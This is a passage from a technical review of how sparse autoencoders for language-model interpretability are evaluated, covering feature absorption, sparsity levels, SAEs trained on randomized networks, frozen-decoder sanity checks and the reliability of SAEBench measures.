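For Gemma 2 2B, they nested five dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, splitting and one of two tests of isolating concepts, and absorption stayed low. Heavier weights on the inner dictionaries scored better on the other test, for reasons they could not explain. They also showed that a single weight can't always cancel both faults for every latent, so some of each remains.

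### The wrong number of active latents

Hedging can be caused by having too few latents in the dictionary or too few active latents per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on an average input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still got many right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

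Training pushes an SAE with a low L0 towards these mixtures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restricted the true dictionary to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73. They proved that whenever L0 is below the true value, small changes to the correct dictionary can lower the error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there. Starting with a low L0 and raising it to 11 did not fully repair the latents, but starting high and lowering it did.

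This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. At a low L0, a design that found the model's true features would have higher reconstruction error than one that mixed them. Mixing features also makes a latent less reliable as an alarm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. The latent would fire less strongly on a text that combined them, and a safety check needs to handle such unusual combinations.

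Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating a language model's true L0 from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. K-sparse probes also did best at roughly that L0 on over 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

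The estimate is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the average was almost flat over a wide range. In another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so there may be no single value that suits every latent. The first-letter latents of Chanin and colleagues also scored best at a much lower L0, between 25 and 100. But those scores are for single latents on one narrow task, whereas the later probes could combine up to 16.

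If the right L0 is near 200, some of the absorption in published comparisons comes from SAEs that were too sparse, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggested for feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues measured their main gain at an L0 of 40.

### Can absorption be removed without another cost?

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that ordinary sparsity rules judge one token at a time. On a single token nothing discourages an SAE from using a different latent for the same feature than it used on the last one. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch. For each latent i, it finds the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar, and adds

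$$\cos^2(d_i, d_j)\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\big)$$

$Z_i$ is the vector of latent i's values across the batch, and $\|Z_i\|$ is its Euclidean norm. Negative cosines count as zero.

If 100 inputs from the first toy model include 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features, the separate code has a penalty of zero because its two directions are at right angles. In the absorbed code, the squared cosine between the directions is 0.5. The latents' activation vectors over the 100 inputs have lengths √20 and √10, which sum to about 7.63, so the penalty is 0.5 × 7.63, or about 3.8. With enough weight on the penalty, the separate code has a lower total loss.

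On the lengths alone, the separate code would also be better than full absorption, because its sum is lower (7.24 compared with 7.63). But the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child's latent has absorbed one third of the parent's direction. The guarantee that Jin and colleagues derive from the lengths therefore applies only when the degree of absorption is above a threshold, which gets lower as the parent occurs alone more often. They checked 4,555 absorbed pairs in trained SAEs and found that 88.1% met this condition. The rest were cases of slight absorption.

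Adding the penalty to BatchTopK SAEs reduced absorption and splitting without making the reconstruction less faithful, as measured by either the model's loss or the change in its output distribution. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 between 60 and 120. The penalty also beat OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption in this comparison, but they reconstructed less accurately. The penalty also worked on two models with 8 billion parameters.

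Researchers can reduce absorption with little measured downside, but nobody has eliminated it. When Jin and colleagues doubled the weight of the penalty, absorption fell further but reconstruction began to worsen. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours also worsened reconstruction. They also acknowledge that the penalty could suppress a real difference between two distinct features that happen to have similar directions. None of their measures tests directly for hedging, so C²R may share some of the hidden drawback of Matryoshka training.

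## Sparse autoencoders trained on randomized networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how many of its latents have descriptions that predict where they fire. This assumes that latents with accurate descriptions reflect something the model learned. One way to test this is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing and score the SAE's latents the same way.

### Null models

A network with random weights can serve as a null model, a comparison case that lacks learned computation. If SAEs score as highly on a measure when trained on a random network as when trained on a trained one, researchers can't conclude from a high score that an SAE found learned computation.

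Other interpretability methods have failed this kind of test. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for researchers to study how training shapes a model, gives the example of saliency maps. These maps highlight the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, but they look plausible even for untrained networks.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the practice of describing a unit by the inputs that activate it most. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports their results. The researchers showed annotators the sentences whose vectors in BERT, an older language model, extended furthest along a chosen direction. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. The samples were small, with 25 coordinates and 33 random directions. Still, a convincing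 pattern in the top examples was not evidence that a direction had a special role in BERT.

### How automated scoring works

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to read, so language models write the descriptions and grade them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely available pipeline for this, with three steps:

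1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages in which one latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a language model, and test how well it predicts where the latent fires.

They put the cost of describing a million latents at about $200.

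The older method for the last step is simulation, which Cunningham and colleagues used. The scoring model predicts the latent's value on every token, which takes a lot of compute. Simulation is also more detailed than necessary, because a latent is inactive on almost all tokens and the main question is whether it fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

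Paulo and colleagues warn that descriptions which name the token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is just "the word bank". In a fuzzing test, the scoring model can get every answer right by accepting passages with "bank" marked and rejecting those with "the" marked, even though the description leaves out the rivers. In a detection test, it would also accept passages about money that contain "bank", which would lower the score if the test included any.

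Researchers often report the result as an AUROC. For fuzzing, this is the chance that the scoring model rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1.

### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these tests to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their layers and in their embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network:

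| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The re-randomized networks have new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. This keeps the overall scale of the weights but removes all other learned structure. In the noise control, a word such as "paper" enters the network as a different random vector each time it occurs, so latents have nothing consistent to respond to and descriptions of them should fail.

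Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, then described and scored 100 random latents from each SAE.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In Pythia-70M, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained model, but this gap narrowed as model size increased. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. Variance explained, which measures reconstruction accuracy, was broadly similar for every version except the noise control, where it was often far lower.

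The overlap persisted when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data or changed the width and sparsity of the SAEs, though they ran these checks only on some of the smaller models. Another weakness of the score is that it can miss poor reconstruction. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token reconstructed activations clearly worse than the full-sized SAE, but its latents scored about as well. The score can detect some kinds of failure, since it fell when they trained an SAE on just one million tokens, most sharply in the later layers.

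These results come from one model family, one text collection and one model that wrote the descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the text corpus, the sample of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording together affect automated scores more than the type of SAE does. For Pythia-160M, the agreement between latents' fuzzing scores on different corpora was 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Heap and colleagues' comparison between versions is less exposed to this problem than their absolute scores are, because they used the same pipeline for every version and an average over 100 latents is steadier than the score of any one latent.

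### Why loss recovered doesn't help

The loss-recovered score might seem a natural way to separate trained networks from random ones, since it depends on what the model predicts. But it has no useful meaning for a randomized network, which predicts badly with or without the SAE. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.82. Suppose a randomized model has a loss of 10.90, which becomes 10.88 with the SAE in place and 10.82 with the activation set to zero. The formula gives

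$$1 - \frac{10.88 - 10.90}{10.82 - 10.90} = 1 - \frac{-0.02}{-0.08} = 0.75$$

The SAE appears to recover 75% of the loss, although the model had no predictive ability to recover and deleting the activation slightly improved its performance.

### Latents for single words

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ between trained and randomized models, and they published a random sample of latents from Pythia-6.9B. Each of the nine latents from randomized versions of the model fires on a single token, regardless of its meaning in context. One fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, training simulators and Asics shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 fires on both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies. The trained sample also includes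 a simple latent for the word "Security", at layer 0.

To measure this difference, they calculated how widely a latent's firing spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation, across its top passages, that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The "trainers" latent has an entropy of 0 because all of its activation in the top passages falls on one token. A latent that divided its activation equally among eight tokens would have an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

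In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent things that many different words can express. In the randomized versions, entropy was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. In the noise control, entropy was high throughout because those latents fire on unrelated tokens.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is good, so it has to be read together with the description score. When Heap and colleagues plotted the two for each latent in Pythia-6.9B, the noise control's latents had high entropy and low scores. In the randomized versions, scores fell as entropy rose, so the latents with good descriptions were mostly those for single tokens. Only the trained model also had latents with high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens that fit one description, and averaging the scores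 hides this group.

Heap and colleagues call token entropy a preliminary measure and don't equate it with abstractness. The measure can miss learned structure in latents that fire on a single token. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text, and one of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. These latents would have an entropy near zero, like the one for "trainers", although the model has to use the surrounding text to distinguish the contexts.

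### Why random networks have sparse structure

An SAE can learn single-token latents from an untrained network, because even a random embedding matrix gives each token its own fixed vector. Each position in a text holds one token out of a large vocabulary, so the input is already sparse. Heap and colleagues consider two ways this could lead to good SAE scores at later layers. The random layers may preserve the text's sparse structure, or they may add to it.

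Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise,

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ gives the features new directions, $WD$, but leaves the list $z$ unchanged. If five features were active before, the same five are active after. The result is still a sparse sum of directions, which is the kind of data an SAE can describe.

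Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with two layers. They made toy data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as a control. They compared how sparsely an SAE could code each dataset, for a given amount of variance explained, before and after it passed through the network. The toy data allowed a much sparser code than the noise before the network, but the difference was small afterward because the noise could then be coded sparsely too. The random layers had apparently created sparse structure in the noise.

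The same happened with GloVe vectors, an older set of word vectors learned from text. These were less sparse than the toy data to begin with, and passing them through a random network made them easier to code sparsely.

Heap and colleagues leave open whether a randomized transformer mainly preserves structure from its input or creates sparsity. Created sparsity might explain good reconstruction, but it seems less able to explain good descriptions on its own, because a description needs a latent to track something consistent in the text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers some evidence for preservation, using a method that looks for concepts in a model's individual dimensions without an SAE. Three untrained models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and their trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores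 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers.

### The one-layer experiment of 2023

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a randomized network in "Towards Monosemanticity" to test whether their latents reflected the model or only the text, since an activation depends on both. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations that made much sense.

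Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which automated scores distinguished random from trained networks. But the appendix to "Towards Monosemanticity" reports that, for the score based on where latents fire, the median was higher for the randomized network. That network had more single-token latents, which were very easy to predict because they fired on their token even at weak activations. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the randomized one scored about as poorly as ordinary neurons. The 2023 result anticipates both the later result and its explanation.

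The trained model did score higher on two other measures. One was a human rating, on which it scored higher partly because the scale included points for sensible effects on the model's output. For the other, a language model used a latent's description to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for latents from the trained model, 53% for the trained model's neurons and 50%, which is chance, for the randomized network.

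Random weights guarantee that last figure, but the comparison is still informative. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on the part of the network that follows them. If a latent's description also fits its effect on later computation, that match can't come from the text alone.

### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a test that single-token latents can't pass. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, so a model has to infer where the pieces are. The researchers know every position, so they can check whether latents match facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

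They used two scores. Coverage takes the best F1 score that any one latent achieves for each fact, and averages these over all the facts. Board reconstruction uses only latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact, predicts the whole board from them, and measures F1 for the result. They compared SAEs on the trained models with SAEs on versions with random weights:

| Game and score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
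|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs on random networks recovered almost none of the board. The SAEs on trained models did far better, though still worse than linear probes.

Heap and colleagues reply that games differ from language. A word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in text matches concepts, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. This may partly explain the different results, but the scores also measure different things. A latent that fires on one written move can have an excellent description and still carry little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues chose facts that require computation, whereas a latent can get a full fuzzing score just by recognizing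 a word. The two results are compatible, and the board-game scores avoid the fault that Heap and colleagues found. But they require a known list of facts, which ordinary language doesn't provide.

### A broader set of measures

*SAEBench* (2025) includes a similar comparison for language, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, in line with Heap and colleagues' results. But the trained model did clearly better on sparse probing and on a test that involves removing an unwanted cue from a classifier by switching off latents.

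On one measure, targeted probe perturbation, latents from the random network scored better than those from the trained network. The measure tests whether removing the latents for one concept harms a probe for that concept and leaves other probes alone. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence of learned features either. The random network may have scored better because latents for single words seldom overlap, so removing some of them has few side effects.

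Even the sparse probing result needs careful interpretation, because linear probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. An SAE on the random model therefore had less information available from the start. The 84% accuracy also shows that a classifier can learn a lot about a text from a network that has only mixed its words together.

### Differences between the dictionaries

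Heap and colleagues first titled their study "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". They later changed the title to place the fault in the measures, and they write that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. Two studies that compare dictionaries without using descriptions support this possibility.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a randomized copy and found little similarity, even at the same layer. Separate SAEs trained on the non-randomized model were more similar to each other. Latents from the two networks can therefore get similar scores even though the dictionaries they form are very different.

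Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a difference in how the directions are arranged. They measured the smallest interference between latents that a linear readout of a dictionary allows, relative to the theoretical minimum for $F$ latents in $d$ dimensions:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \left(1/h_i - 1\right)}{F^2/d - F}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ overlaps with no other latent, and gets smaller as the overlap grows. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane each have $h_i = 2/3$, which gives the minimum ratio, $R = 1$. Uneven crowding raises the ratio. For example, if two of the directions coincide and the third is at right angles to them, the values of $h_i$ are ½, ½ and 1, and $R$ is 1.33.

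The crowding ratio was almost exactly 1 for large sets of random directions. It ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for the 40 released matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined, most of them SAE dictionaries. They then trained SAEs the same way on a model and on a randomly initialized copy. At all ten layers compared, the SAEs trained on the random copy had ratios close to the minimum, between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The crowding therefore came from what the model had learned, not from the SAE's training. This result comes from a single pair of models, and the lowest ratio among the released matrices is within the range for the random copy, so the ratio can't be used as a general pass mark.

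The enumeration argument depends on identifying which latents correspond to features, and neither comparison does this. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting results for a randomized network beside those for the trained one, to show how much of a score depends on training the network. This doesn't control for the SAE's training, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests by keeping the model trained and freezing parts of the SAE at random values.

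## Tests with known features, random dictionaries and repeated benchmarks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs and trained the rest on activations from real language models. They also ran a simpler test on activations they had built from a list of features, so they knew which features the SAEs should find.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

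Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the number in each activation. For each feature, they looked for a latent that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features occurred on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not show how much they differed in recovering the features. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

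Training favors common features because the loss is an average over inputs. The features were about equally strong when present, so the benefit of learning one depended on how often it occurred. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could ignore the rarest half and reconstruct the activations almost as well.

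When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. Frequency can't explain this result. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions.

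These percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because the artificial space is so crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.37 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, the figure is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built that benchmark, estimate that a billion features would be about that crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Less crowding should make features easier to recover from realistic data, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that such data would only be harder, since real features are correlated and theirs were independent.

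### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, some of them correlated, in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to hierarchies in which children of the same parent can't be active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than there are features.

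Each latent was scored as a detector for the feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. Changing L0 only traded precision against recall, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because each probe had a threshold tuned on labelled data, whereas a latent counted as firing at any value above zero.

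Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' failures can't be due to features that aren't directions, a common defence when SAEs fail on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found a case in which better reconstruction went with worse features. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. It explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, as expected. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the features even less well. Greater overlap between directions gives this flexible encoder more ways to build an activation out of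 the wrong ones.

Even with known features, it is hard to say which type of SAE is best. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best in these runs, but worst when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark. The two teams scored the matches differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified the Matryoshka training to revive more dead latents.

### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

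- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that latents detect stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

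The autoencoders were trained on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions. If high scores require learned directions, the frozen versions should score much lower.

The frozen versions scored close to the fully trained SAE, with 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one word to another. For example, copying some values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone.

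However, the probing and editing figures come from different frozen versions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
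| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on editing but not on probing. The SAE with a frozen decoder came close to the trained one on one-latent probing but was far behind on editing. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good.

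Some of the ties on editing mean very little. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, whether frozen or not. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on one part and 1 on the other, for an average of 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

A test by Chanin helps explain why SAEs with frozen decoders do well on probing. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same, because both measures use only the encoder. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can do well on measures that ignore the decoder.

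Chanin also randomized both the SAE's encoder and decoder while keeping its L0 the same. The five-latent probing score fell from 0.86 to 0.74, the interpretability score from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.70 to 0.29. So these measures can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, but a respectable score may be close to a random SAE's.

The frozen encoder result is harder to dismiss, because the latents detect random directions, yet about 30% of them still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates the probing scores. The test picks the best latent for each concept, and for almost any concept, some of the 73,728 latents will track it by chance.

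### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen SAE gives the closest match on editing, so a lot depends on whether it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes that it makes to its directions as vanishingly small. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of a feature, both of length 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions they are almost certainly close to right angles, so the latent can move to

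$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but not the partial match described above.

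The paper's own results also suggest that the decoder learned a lot in the soft-frozen SAE, the version that matched the trained SAE on editing. When the decoder directions started out the same way but were fixed, the SAE explained 43.0% of the variance and had an editing score of 0.56. Letting the directions move within the limit raised these to 78.5% and 0.73. The increase in explained variance closed 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE.

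They also tested tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the SAE explained 69.1% of the variance and scored 0.64 on one-latent probing and 0.68 on editing. A latent under this limit can still have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature. A small turn towards the features may be enough for successful editing, or the editing test may not require very accurate directions.

The choice of 0.8 was based on how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. This suggests that a soft-frozen SAE is more like an ordinary SAE early in training than like a random one.

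These points don't fully resolve the problems with the measures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. Random dictionaries are also a useful baseline for agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the similarity between random ones.

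### What SAEBench measures

Most of these scores come from *SAEBench*, which brought eight measures together in 2025:

| Measure | What a good score requires |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts well with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | A description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents can classify labelled text |
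| Feature absorption | First-letter latents don't leave their work to other latents |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept |

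SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. In its training data, for instance, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can use gender to guess the profession. The test removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures accuracy on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

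$A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned the profession directly. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, and the clean classifier reaches 90%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

TPP uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. Suppose removing the main latents for "attorney" lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3. The score is the difference, 12 points, or 0.12.

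SAEBench trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve the other measures. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, but wide ones with an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and interpretability but worsened absorption and, for most types, SCR.

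The team concluded that researchers should look at all the measures together and not combine them into one score. That advice works only if each measure is sound. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five measures, but two of those, SCR and TPP, later did badly in an audit.

### Running the same test again

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six measures from the current version of SAEBench. It left out unlearning and absorption, and included a newer form of sparse probing. In one part of the audit, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed, to see how much the scores varied.

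For one-latent sparse probing, the average score was 0.722 and the standard deviation was 0.009. The difference between two independent runs varies more than a single run does, by a factor of √2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the usual 95% test multiplies by 2.78 instead of 1.96:

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$$

The minimum reliable difference in score between two SAEs with one run each is 0.035, and a smaller gap could easily be noise. The headline probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 are closer together than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but their runs varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for the fully trained SAE.

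The threshold differs greatly between measures. It was 0.004 for the newer form of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. For TPP with ten latents removed, the threshold comes to about 0.04 and the average score was 0.025, so one SAE could score twice as high as another by chance. These thresholds are rough guides because noise also depends on the SAE. One-latent probing was about half as noisy on a narrower SAE for the same layer.

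### Comparing the scores with known features

A measure can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP that used the benchmark's known features as concepts. Interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so this test could not include them.

Chanin then ranked the SAEs by each measure and by how closely their latents matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

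| Measure | Latents used or removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. Its main weakness was that nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features with 16 latents, even though some matched the true features much better than others. Sparse probing is therefore better for identifying a poor SAE than for choosing between good ones.

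At the standard setting of ten latents, TPP scores had no relation to true quality. They had a correlation of 0.42 on features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to have learned, though Chanin had included those features as a control that should show no relation.

SCR seems acceptable at ten latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built with the true directions and values. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how variably the synthetic features fired. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain.

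### Scores that fall as the SAE trains

In the last part of the audit, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Sparse probing, interpretability and the overall RAVEL score rose during training, as one would hope. But TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting.

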